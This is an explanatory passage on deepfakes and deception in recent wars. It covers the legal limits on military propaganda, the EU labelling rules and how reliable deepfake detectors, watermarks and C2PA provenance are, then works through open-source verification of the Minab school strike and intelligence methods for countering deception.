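States disagree on whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain says it is not, while France and Germany say it is. States that accept the rule could apply it more easily to an intrusion into a television station's computers than to the false bulletin the intruders broadcast. In either case, the injured state must also show that another state was responsible, which is often difficult when the operators hide behind contractors or invented people.

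A 1936 convention on broadcasting prohibits transmitting false information likely to harm "good international understanding", but few states have joined it. The law is much clearer about forgeries used to justify a war. A fake video of an attack does not give a state a right of self-defence, because that right depends on an actual armed attack. Nasu compares such a video with the Mukden incident of 1931, which the Japanese army staged as a pretext for invading Manchuria.

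### How the United States protects its own public

American doctrine prohibits military deception that targets, misleads or tries to influence Congress, the American public or the American news media. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply this ban to planning as well as execution, and to implicit as well as explicit targeting. The armed forces also may not use their press officers to misinform American or international media in ways that influence decisions or opinion in the United States.

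Congress also sets limits through its control of spending. According to Protect Democracy (2026), an American non-profit, spending laws have since 1951 barred the government from funding "publicity or propaganda" within the United States. A permanent statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 2241a*, applies a similar ban to the Department of Defense unless another law specifically authorises the spending.

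The covert action statute, which covers operations abroad in which the government hides its role, also forbids any such action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. But its definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", and a provision reproduced by CustomsMobile places clandestine military operations in the information environment in that category. The military's own secret influence campaigns therefore have to follow the spending bans and the Pentagon's rules, but probably not the covert action statute's ban.

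These rules were easier to follow when influence operations used leaflets or local radio. A post written for readers in Manila can reach Filipino Americans in California within seconds, and an American newspaper may quote it the next day. Whether the covert action statute applies depends on whom the government intends to influence, and the spending bans apply to propaganda "within the United States", so neither clearly covers a foreign operation that Americans happen to see. The Joint Chiefs require a review to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the chance of influencing Americans, which implies that some may be influenced anyway.

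The channel matters more than the technology here. A cloned voice on an enemy battalion's radio net is unlikely to mislead a senator, but a deepfake posted on X easily could. Fake accounts pose the same problem as deepfakes because Americans who read them cannot tell that the government runs them.

### Labels in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It also requires professional users who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical work. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though an amendment gave companies whose generators were already on the market a few more months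 to add the marks.

The Act does not apply to AI systems when they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers contractors as well as ministries. A European army could therefore make an unlabelled deepfake to deceive an enemy commander without breaking the Act. A company that sells its generator to the public must still mark the output, even if some of its customers are soldiers. The exclusion would no longer apply if a defence ministry used a military system to make an unlabelled video for an election campaign at home.

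The labelling duties do little against the forgeries in recent wars. A Russian officer who needs a flag video has no reason to obey them, and a private person who fakes a missile strike for fun isn't covered by the duty on professional users. The machine-readable marks could be more useful if they survive long enough for someone to read them, because the generator adds them without the forger's help.

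### Should democracies use deepfakes?

Major John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer, argued in a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute that the United States should develop deepfakes for armed conflict but not use them outside it. He was responding to news that US Special Operations Command was looking for such tools. In wartime, deepfakes could save lives by making a commander seem to be in several places at once or confusing an enemy while troops move towards their objective. He thinks the damage to American credibility would outweigh any benefit in peacetime.

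The humanitarian argument is serious. If a forged order persuades a battalion to leave a town, the attackers may not have to shell it, and soldiers and civilians on both sides may survive. But no public evidence shows that a deepfake has produced such a result, and older methods, such as the loudspeakers that Ukraine dropped near Lyptsi, can also draw an enemy away without impersonating a real person.

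One of Tramazzo's own examples shows how hard it would be to deceive only the enemy. He imagines that Zelensky is killed but continues to appear on the news, commenting on the battlefield and congratulating his soldiers. Zelensky might have consented to this in advance, but Ukrainians would not know who was governing them. An American president's staff could not do the same without misleading Congress, the public and the press.

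Israel's deception of Hamas in May 2021 did similar harm. The army reportedly spread false information about an advance into Gaza to lure fighters into tunnels it was about to bomb, which Nasu cites as a lawful ruse. Foreign news organisations reported a ground invasion after hearing of it from the army. A spokesman blamed a misunderstanding, but many journalists suspected that the army had used them. The American rules would have prohibited a plan to mislead American reporters in this way.

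Governments also need credibility to defend themselves against deception. When Iran claimed to have hit the Abraham Lincoln, US Central Command answered with a photograph and a video of the ship. Iran could have dismissed both if Central Command had been known for making deepfakes. Before the invasion of Ukraine, US officials warned that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext, and that warning also depended on people believing them.

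The argument from precedent is weaker, since Russia and Iran did not wait for a democracy to go first. Restraint could still influence undecided governments, and it would matter if states tried to agree on a rule. Jensen and Crockett suggest banning publicly available deepfakes in armed conflict, partly to preserve people's trust in what they see. Akkuş doubts that states would adopt legal reforms quickly enough to matter. A democracy that wanted such a ban could limit its wartime deceptions to military channels, where a forged order would mislead few people beyond a battalion's officers.

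## Can forged media be detected and genuine media proved?

Enforcing a ban on public deepfakes would require a way to tell them from genuine recordings. People can look for mistakes in a picture, and detection software can search it for statistical traces of a generator. Companies that make generators can hide watermarks in their output, and camera makers and publishers can attach signed records of where a picture came from. None of these methods shows whether a caption is true, so investigators also compare what a picture shows with other evidence.

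### What people can see and hear

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, short silent clips of people speaking. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The volunteers recognised 76 per cent of the real clips but only 52.6 per cent of the fakes.

The paper calls the second figure barely better than chance, which is a little too pessimistic. The volunteers called 24 per cent of the real clips fake. People who were just as suspicious but could see no difference would have caught only 24 per cent of the fakes, so the volunteers could evidently see some difference. But they caught only 25 per cent of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, had made from a real opening frame, so they could barely tell those clips from real video.

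People are also poor judges of their own ability to spot deepfakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 79 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of deepfakes, but felt equally confident about both.

The main change with voices has been in how people judge genuine recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) compared 1,768 players of an online listening game with players of a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious. This is plausible, but the later game also used newer collections of genuine recordings, which may have been harder to judge.

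Training helps only a little. Players learned the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after the fifteenth, though some of the worse players may have quit by then. People who learn to look for mistakes can also find them in real pictures. Rigot describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online for food. Social media users accused him of being AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles.

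### What software can find

Detection software usually learns from labelled examples of real and fake media. It gives each file a score and classifies any file above a chosen threshold as fake. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake file a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent, while random guessing gives 50 per cent.

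Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors trained on a 2019 collection of videos with altered faces. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 per cent on the swapped and animated faces of *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a newer collection, but between 44 and 70 per cent on clips from seven recent generators. Older methods inserted an altered face into a real video, which left traces around the face, but the new generators create the whole scene, so there is no boundary to detect. When real videos were compared with clips from the commercial generator Grok Imagine, one detector rated the real video as more likely to be fake about 86 per cent of the time.

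Newer training data solves part of the problem. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one open generator, HunyuanVideo, it scored at least 93 per cent on three of four commercial generators it had not been trained on, but only 70 per cent on the fourth, Kling. Training it on clips from LTX instead made it slightly worse on average. A detector's advertised accuracy therefore applies to the generators its makers tested, and a forger can use a different one.

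Compression causes further errors. Social media sites shrink uploaded files by discarding detail too fine for most viewers to notice, and detectors often rely on that detail. Heavy compression lowered detectors' scores on whole videos by an average of 7.5 per cent in the *Celeb-DF++* tests. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) found that compressing images made some detectors worse at telling real from fake and made others classify every compressed image as fake. War footage often passes through several messaging apps before an analyst sees it, and each may compress it again.

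Partly forged clips are hard to detect because many detectors average their scores over several frames, often 32. If a forged soldier appears in two of the 32 frames, and those two score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.15 and the clip passes as genuine. In the Ukrainian flag videos, much of each frame is also real.

Commercial detectors have similar weaknesses. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a NewsGuard study, tested five of them on 15 genuine images connected with the Iran war and two AI-edited versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the image's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many images each tool labelled AI-generated.

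| Tool | Genuine images | Light edits | Edits that changed the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard also reports Hive's last result as nine images out of 15, which would be 60 per cent.)

The two tools that never flagged a genuine image missed the most serious forgeries. Fifteen genuine images are too few to show that a tool rarely makes false accusations, since one that wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine images would still pass all 15 about one time in five. Hive also misjudged the real video of Netanyahu in a coffee shop, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background.

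### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose a newsroom screens 10,000 clips, of which 100 are forged, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips. The detector will flag 90 forged clips and 495 genuine ones.

Forged clips flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Genuine clips flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

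Share of alarms that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 90 ÷ 585 = 15 per cent

The detector is still useful for deciding what to examine. The newsroom's staff have 585 clips to check instead of 10,000, and only 10 of the 9,415 clips that passed are forged. But a person who posts that a clip is forged because the detector flagged it will be wrong more than five times in six.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few forgeries. If the detector caught all 100 forgeries, 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine clips instead of 5, the share would rise to 48 per cent.

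The result also depends on which clips people test. If half of the 10,000 were forged, 95 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be correct. An analyst who tests only clips that already look suspicious is closer to this situation than a platform that scans everything.

If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would flag 81 of the 90 forgeries and about 25 of the 495 genuine clips, so 77 per cent of the clips flagged by both would be forgeries. But detectors' mistakes are probably not independent. Executives at three of the companies in NewsGuard's test blamed false alarms on poor image quality, such as low resolution or compression, and the same blurred photograph can confuse several tools.

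### Watermarks

A company can make its generator's output easier to identify by adding a hidden pattern, called a watermark. Google's SynthID, the watermark in one of the fake satellite images from the Iran war, can also mark audio, text and video, according to The Intercept (2026).

A simple watermark for pictures could use a secret key to divide a picture's million pixels at random into two halves. The image generator makes one half brighter by one step on a scale of 256 and the other half one step darker, a change too small to see. Software with the key then compares the average brightness of the two halves. In a typical unmarked picture, the averages are almost always within 0.3 of a step of each other, but in a marked one they differ by about 2. Even if compression destroyed three-quarters of the pattern, the remaining difference of 0.5 would still be detectable. SynthID uses neural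 networks to add and find a more complicated pattern, but its detector also looks for a signal that Google put there instead of guessing from the picture's appearance.

A watermark can quickly expose a fake image. In 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in a picture that appeared to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in great distress in a hospital bed. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark survives screenshots, resizing and compression.

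A SynthID mark shows that Google's AI processed a file, but not how much the AI changed it. Google confirmed this to Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, according to the charity's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that a genuine photograph of the American congressman watching football with his father carried an AI watermark because someone had digitally altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy. A propagandist could exploit this by running a real photograph of an atrocity through an AI editor, changing almost nothing, and publishing the positive watermark test as proof that the photograph is fake.

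The public tools for reading the mark have also made errors. The Intercept asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about an image the White House had posted and got contradictory answers. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes the same problem with a video. These errors may come from the chatbot that reports the result rather than from the watermark. In October, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five politicians' images as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

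A missing watermark does not prove whether a picture is forged, because cameras and many generators do not add one. A forger can also run an open model on his own computer and leave the watermark out, or damage it afterwards. Suppose an analyst thinks a picture is as likely to be forged as genuine, and that 30 per cent of such forgeries carry a readable watermark. Finding none should lower the estimated chance of forgery only from 50 to 41 per cent.

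### Signed provenance records

Photographers need a way to show that their pictures are genuine. C2PA is an open standard for provenance records, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations.

When a camera that supports C2PA takes a picture, it calculates a hash, a long number that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the matching public key. An editor who later crops the picture can add a second signed record that refers to the first.

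Anyone can then check the picture with free software. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also uses the public key to confirm the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority that has not withdrawn it. A forger who changes the picture or the date cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key.

A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing an AI video and get a properly signed photograph. Cameras can also sign images they should not. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer found that a Z6III would combine an unsigned image with a new exposure and sign the result. The company then revoked its certificates.

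Records also get lost because many platforms delete attached data when users upload a file, and screenshots never include it. Most genuine war footage comes from ordinary phones and has no record, so viewers should not treat unsigned footage as suspect.

### The danger to witnesses and soldiers

The details that make a record convincing can put people in danger. Coordinates attached to a photograph may reveal a soldier's position to enemy artillery. A name or camera serial number in a record could lead the police to a person who filmed a massacre. After the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Human Rights Watch researchers could not safely contact witnesses or families, according to Inkstick.

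C2PA does not require a name or a location, and a publisher can remove such details from an earlier record, leaving a note that something was removed. A human rights group could examine the original with all its data, delete whatever identifies the witness and sign the published copy itself. The public would have to trust the group but would not need to know who the witness was. Editing a picture for safety can also make it easier to discredit, as Khanna's photograph showed. A witness who blurs bystanders' faces with an AI tool may give an army grounds to dismiss the picture as AI-generated.

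Deleting the data does not always hide the person who filmed, because investigators and secret police can often work out the camera's position from the view alone.

### How investigators checked the Minab strike

When forensic tests are inconclusive, investigators check whether a video fits the other evidence about the event. The Minab strike is a good example because most of the footage came from one side in the war, which had an interest in how people viewed the strike.

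On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring base of the IRGC, Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian authorities reported that about 170 people died, most of them children. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a journalist describes checking a video of the damaged building, starting that morning. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, found none from before that day. The journalist then spent about half an hour comparing trees and the building's outline with satellite images of the street a source had named. Two other investigators independently found the same coordinates.

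Some opponents of Iran's government claimed that an IRGC rocket had misfired, and posted a picture of the supposed launch. It showed snow-capped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab, in Iran's hot south. An investigator traced the picture to Zanjan, some 800 miles away. A screenshot in which the IRGC seemed to confess came from a Telegram channel that supported restoring the monarchy. An account's history can also provide clues. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, recommends checking what platforms disclose about where an account is really based.

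None of this established who had fired the missile. Then Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a video of a missile hitting the base. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*, interviewed Carlos Gonzales, head of research at Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators. His team matched the trees, walls and power poles in the video with satellite images, then used the shadows to work out the time of day. They looked for signs of AI or other alteration last, and found none. They identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States had among the countries in the war.

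Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examines two more videos, which Iran's foreign ministry released later. The investigators drew lines of sight on a satellite image and worked out that the first was filmed from an electricity substation about 2.5 kilometres away. That video shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds. The fourth hit the area around the school, but Bellingcat could not tell whether it struck the school or another damaged building only 100 metres away.

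Other evidence supports the second video, though its annotations and out-of-order frames would be reason enough to distrust it on its own. One of its explosions also appears in the Mehr video from a different angle, and satellite images taken after the attack show damage to the buildings hit in the video.

The shadows helped to put the videos in order. The sun's direction at a given place, date and time is known exactly, so the direction of a shadow on a map gives the approximate time of filming. The estimated times were between 10:30 and 11:30 for the first video and between 13:30 and 14:30 for the Mehr video. Shadows in separate footage of the smouldering school matched the earlier time. Bellingcat concluded that there had been at least two waves of strikes and that the first had hit the school.

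This evidence is strong because a forger would have had to get the buildings, shadows, damage and second camera angle right, and could not have altered satellite images held by several companies. The evidence does not show why the missile hit the school, but older satellite images suggest a possible reason. The building was part of the base in 2013 and had been walled off from it by 2016. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years, along with 18 videos and photographs of the aftermath and the funerals. According to press reports, a preliminary American military inquiry also found that the United States had probably carried out the strike.

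Doubts about the dead continued anyway. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, while an Indian lawyer said it showed Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, found other pictures of the burial and matched the location to the cemetery in Minab. By then the lawyer's post had more than 600,000 views.

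Satellite checks depend on companies and governments that can delay or alter images. Williams (2026) found that free European images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank were arriving 24 hours late (*EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*). Strick describes a military site near St Petersburg that the Russian service Yandex Maps covered with copied squares of trees to look like forest. Other providers' images showed the buildings.

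### Authenticating an order

Bellingcat identified the missile at Minab eight days after the strike, but a soldier who hears what sounds like his general ordering a retreat may have only minutes to decide whether the order is real. He and the general can agree in advance on a way to prove who is speaking that doesn't depend on voice or appearance.

With a challenge-and-reply code, a soldier and a general hold the same secret table, which changes regularly. The soldier reads out a pair of letters, and the caller must answer with the two letters the table gives for them. An enemy who can copy the general's voice perfectly but lacks the table has one chance in 676 of guessing right. The soldier must not use the same challenge twice, in case the enemy was listening the first time.

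In a call-back, which requires no code, the soldier ends the call and contacts headquarters on a line he already knows. Müller and Choong mention a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer (CFO). Calling the CFO's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

Written orders can carry a digital signature like the one in a C2PA record. The signature should cover the time and a serial number as well as the text, or an enemy could record a genuine order to retreat and resend it a week later. A valid signature shows only that the sender had the key, so a unit that loses a radio to the enemy must report it quickly and everyone must change keys.

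All these methods fail if people skip them, and a forger will try to give them a reason to, such as a burned codebook or an attack minutes away. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), and made him transmit to London. He left out his security check, a deliberate mistake that was supposed to show he was free. SOE ignored the omission and kept sending agents to the Netherlands, and the Germans captured about fifty of them.

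## How do commanders and governments counter deception?

Counter-deception means detecting an opponent's deception, limiting its effect or turning it against its author. SOE missed its chance to do all three in 1942, when its staff attributed the missing security check in Lauwers's messages to carelessness. Judging reports soundly matters at least as much as inspecting them well. A staff can work out much of what it needs to know by reversing the maxims that deceivers use. Governments have a harder job because they must also protect millions of people who have no intelligence staff.

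### Reversing the maxims

Magruder's principle implies that a staff should check most carefully the reports that agree with what it already thinks. Officers can prepare by writing down what they expect, and what would change their minds, before the evidence arrives. In May 1944, for example, German planners could have agreed how many Allied divisions would have to land in Normandy before they stopped calling it a diversion. Once the landing had begun, it was easy to dismiss each new division as part of the diversion.

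The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training text for American military analysts, warns that people who cover one subject for a long time may miss the significance of small changes. Analysts can guard against this by comparing this week's reports with last year's.

Jones's lemma is a reason to look for independent channels. The primer tells analysts to judge a source and its information separately, since an excellent source can pass on third-hand gossip. It also warns of circular reporting, in which copies of one report look like confirmation. Analysts can guard against this by tracing every report to the camera, agent or sensor that produced it and counting only those original sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency complains that analysts too often leave deception to a separate review instead of considering it each time they assess a source.

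An analyst should also ask what the opponent gains if the report is believed. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a CIA veteran's guide to errors of judgement, recommends imagining the position of a foreign deception planner and considering his motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits. Of these, generative AI has mostly changed the means. When almost anyone can copy a general's voice, the analyst learns more from asking who could have accessed the channel and who would benefit. But a report that suits the enemy can still be true, as when an army that has surrounded a garrison wants the garrison to know it.

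Axelrod's work on timing gives a reason not to judge an opponent by small episodes. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy controls one of their agents. A loyal agent reports minor troop movements correctly nine times in ten, and so does a controlled one, because his controllers are building his credibility. After ten correct reports, the chance that the agent is controlled is still 10 per cent. For the same reason, an enemy whose forgeries have been clumsy so far may be saving a better one for a major offensive.

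### A worked example

Heuer's best-known method helps an analyst compare several explanations at once instead of looking for support for a favourite. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in the same book sets out the method in eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, and compares the two in a table. He removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then tries to disprove the explanations. He then tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future events that would change his mind.

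Heuer singles out deception as an explanation that analysts reject too early because they see no sign of it, even though a competent deceiver would leave no obvious sign.

Suppose a brigade is trying to take a town, and its radio operators intercept an order for the garrison to withdraw that night. The voice sounds like the enemy general's. The brigade's intelligence officer considers three explanations: the garrison is leaving, another enemy brigade is about to relieve it, or the enemy wants to lure the attackers into an ambush. The percentages in the table are his estimates of how likely he would be to see each piece of evidence if a given explanation were true.

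| Evidence | Withdrawal | Relief | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voice resembles the general's | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| An online video shows lorries leaving | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Ammunition is still arriving in the town | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (80%) |
| Drones see no relieving brigade on the roads | Consistent (90%) | Inconsistent (30%) | Consistent (90%) |
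| The enemy sent the order unencrypted | Inconsistent (10%) | Inconsistent (10%) | Consistent (50%) |

The voice and the video do not help, because the officer would expect them in all three cases. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness he has.

The withdrawal and relief hypotheses each have two inconsistencies with the evidence and deception has none, so deception comes first in Heuer's rough ranking. But a deceiver can arrange almost any evidence, so the deception hypothesis seldom has many inconsistencies. An analyst who only counts inconsistencies will therefore conclude too often that the enemy is being deceptive.

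The percentages, which Heuer allows as a refinement, give a better answer. Suppose the officer had started with a 60 per cent chance of withdrawal, 30 per cent of relief and 10 per cent of deception. If the three useful items are independent of one another, he can multiply:

Withdrawal: 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0108

Relief: 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0081

Deception: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.0360

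Deception accounts for 0.0360 of the total of 0.0549, or 66 per cent.

This conclusion depends heavily on the missing encryption. If the officer learns that the enemy's encryption equipment failed along the whole front that morning, an unencrypted order is equally likely under every explanation, so it no longer helps to distinguish between them. The chance of deception then falls to 28 per cent and withdrawal becomes the most likely explanation at 41 per cent, although counting inconsistencies would still rank deception first.

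The officer should next look for something the enemy would have to hide. An ambush needs troops, so he could send a drone with a heat camera over the woods outside the town. *Midway Revisited*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a computer-assisted version of Heuer's method based on this idea. The software lists the evidence that a deceiver must conceal and the defender must uncover. The paper's example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. Before the battle, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. At their suggestion, the island's garrison announced in an unencrypted message that it was short of fresh water, and the Japanese soon reported by radio that AF was short of water. A Japanese analyst might have asked why anyone would broadcast such a weakness without encrypting it.

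### Does the method work?

British and American intelligence organisations teach Heuer's method, but the experimental results are disappointing. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The correct choice had a 46 per cent probability.

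Of the analysts who used the method, 36 per cent chose the right tribe, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Each group had only about 25 people, so the result is compatible with a true advantage of more than 20 percentage points for either group. The groups differed more clearly in their use of the tribes' population shares, which 52 per cent of the untrained analysts took into account, compared with only 12 per cent of those using the method. Heuer's table has no obvious place for such starting probabilities. In the example of the radio order, leaving them out would make deception look far more likely than it is.

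Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave and found that those using the method were slightly less accurate. Mandel and colleagues blame the method's scoring rule, which ignores supporting evidence. Under this rule, an explanation that four items strongly support and a fifth strongly contradicts ranks below a rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction.

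A statistical method worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100 per cent, and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging offsets individual mistakes, but it would not help if every analyst had believed the same forged report.

These experiments are a weak test of the method against deception. The instructions said that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts had no reason to doubt his information. They also received a complete list of possible tribes, while an analyst in the field may never think of deception unless prompted. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is a good argument against the scoring rule, but a weaker one against listing the alternatives.

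Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends structured analytic techniques because they force analysts to state their reasoning and challenge their assumptions. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reports that American agencies have made little effort to test that claim. The premise that analysts tend to favour confirming evidence may also need revision. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that most of the Dutch military analysts they tested did not.

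### The cost of suspicion

An intelligence staff that distrusts every report to avoid being deceived will also reject true ones. Five days before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin received a correct warning from an agent in the German air force's headquarters. He wrote on it that the agent was a "disinformer".

The CIA made a similar mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. An earlier defector had warned that the KGB would send false defectors after him, and some CIA officers decided that Nosenko was one. They confined him for more than three years. The agency eventually accepted him as genuine, though some of those officers never did.

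How suspicious a commander should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that entering an abandoned town at once would save a brigade 100 casualties, and that walking into an ambush would cause 300. The brigade should advance only if the chance of a real withdrawal is above 75 per cent, the point at which the expected casualties avoided (0.75 × 100) equal those suffered (0.25 × 300). If an ambush would cause only 50 casualties, a chance above 33 per cent is enough. A commander can often avoid the choice by sending a patrol, which risks ten soldiers instead of the whole brigade and brings back better evidence.

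### Warning people in advance

A government can warn the public about a forgery before it appears. Ukraine did this before the Zelensky deepfake of 2022, though it is unclear how much the warning helped. Warnings also do little to help people tell deepfakes from genuine videos. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British test in which only 21.6 per cent of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, about the rate expected from guessing. People who saw only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something odd as those who saw a mixture. In experiments with written news, general warnings about false stories also made people disbelieve true headlines.

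The United States and Britain gave more specific warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From late 2021 they released intelligence about Russian troop numbers, a plan to install a friendly government in Kyiv, and preparations for staged attacks. On 3 February 2022 American officials said that Russia might film a fake atrocity, with corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks later, the Russian-backed leaders of Donetsk and Luhansk released videos ordering an urgent evacuation because of a supposed Ukrainian threat. Journalists who had heard the warnings quickly checked the files, and the metadata showed that the leaders had recorded the appeals two days earlier.

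The releases did not stop the invasion. They probably made Russia's pretexts less believable in the West and helped allies agree on sanctions, but the invasion itself would have had much of the same effect. No video clearly matching the American description appeared, which could mean the warning worked or the intelligence was wrong. Such warnings are generally hard to evaluate, because a government can claim success whenever the predicted deception does not appear.

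People also had to take much of the intelligence on trust. When reporters asked for proof of the planned video, a State Department spokesman pointed to his own statement. Many remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and French and German officials doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. Zelensky complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. Publishing the evidence may answer doubters, but it may also show the enemy where its secrets are leaking, so a government cannot do this often.

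Inoculation training teaches people to recognise methods of manipulation, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, instead of warning them about one story. Psychologists at Cambridge and elsewhere, working with Google, showed short training videos as YouTube advertisements. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about five percentage points better at recognising the method than people who had not seen the videos. The gain was small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions. Two other psychologists reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Trainers can check for this by testing people on genuine items as well as fake ones.

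### Correcting a forgery

Fact-checks and labels may not remove a forgery's influence on people who have seen it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this at the University of Bristol in three experiments, using deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or misconduct. In two of them, according to the *Supplementary Information for Seeing is Believing*, participants saw John Carter, an invented local politician, apparently filmed secretly in a bar. Some participants were explicitly warned that the video was a deepfake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports that many still relied on it when they judged his guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. This is a problem for laws that depend mainly on labels, such as the EU's.

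Similarly, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes of politicians reduced support for them even among people who suspected a forgery, and that fact-checks repaired only some of the harm.

In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave some participants false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases reduced their intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories.

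The studies may disagree because a researcher's explanation is more thorough than a label. Participants also knew nothing about John Carter except what they saw in the video, so even a discredited confession may have affected their impression of him. Some may have assumed that nobody would forge an accusation without a reason. Research on written misinformation suggests that a correction works better when it replaces the false account with a true one. When Zelensky filmed himself in Kyiv, he gave people a true account as well as a denial.

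### Exposing, removing and punishing

Attribution, or publicly identifying who runs an operation, gives people a reason to distrust it. It can also embarrass a government that wants something from its victim. The Soviet Union was in that position when it disowned the AIDS story in 1987. A government that is already at war has less to lose. Careful attribution also takes time. Citizen Lab published its findings about the Evin Prison videos more than three months after the bombing and still could not prove who was responsible for the videos.

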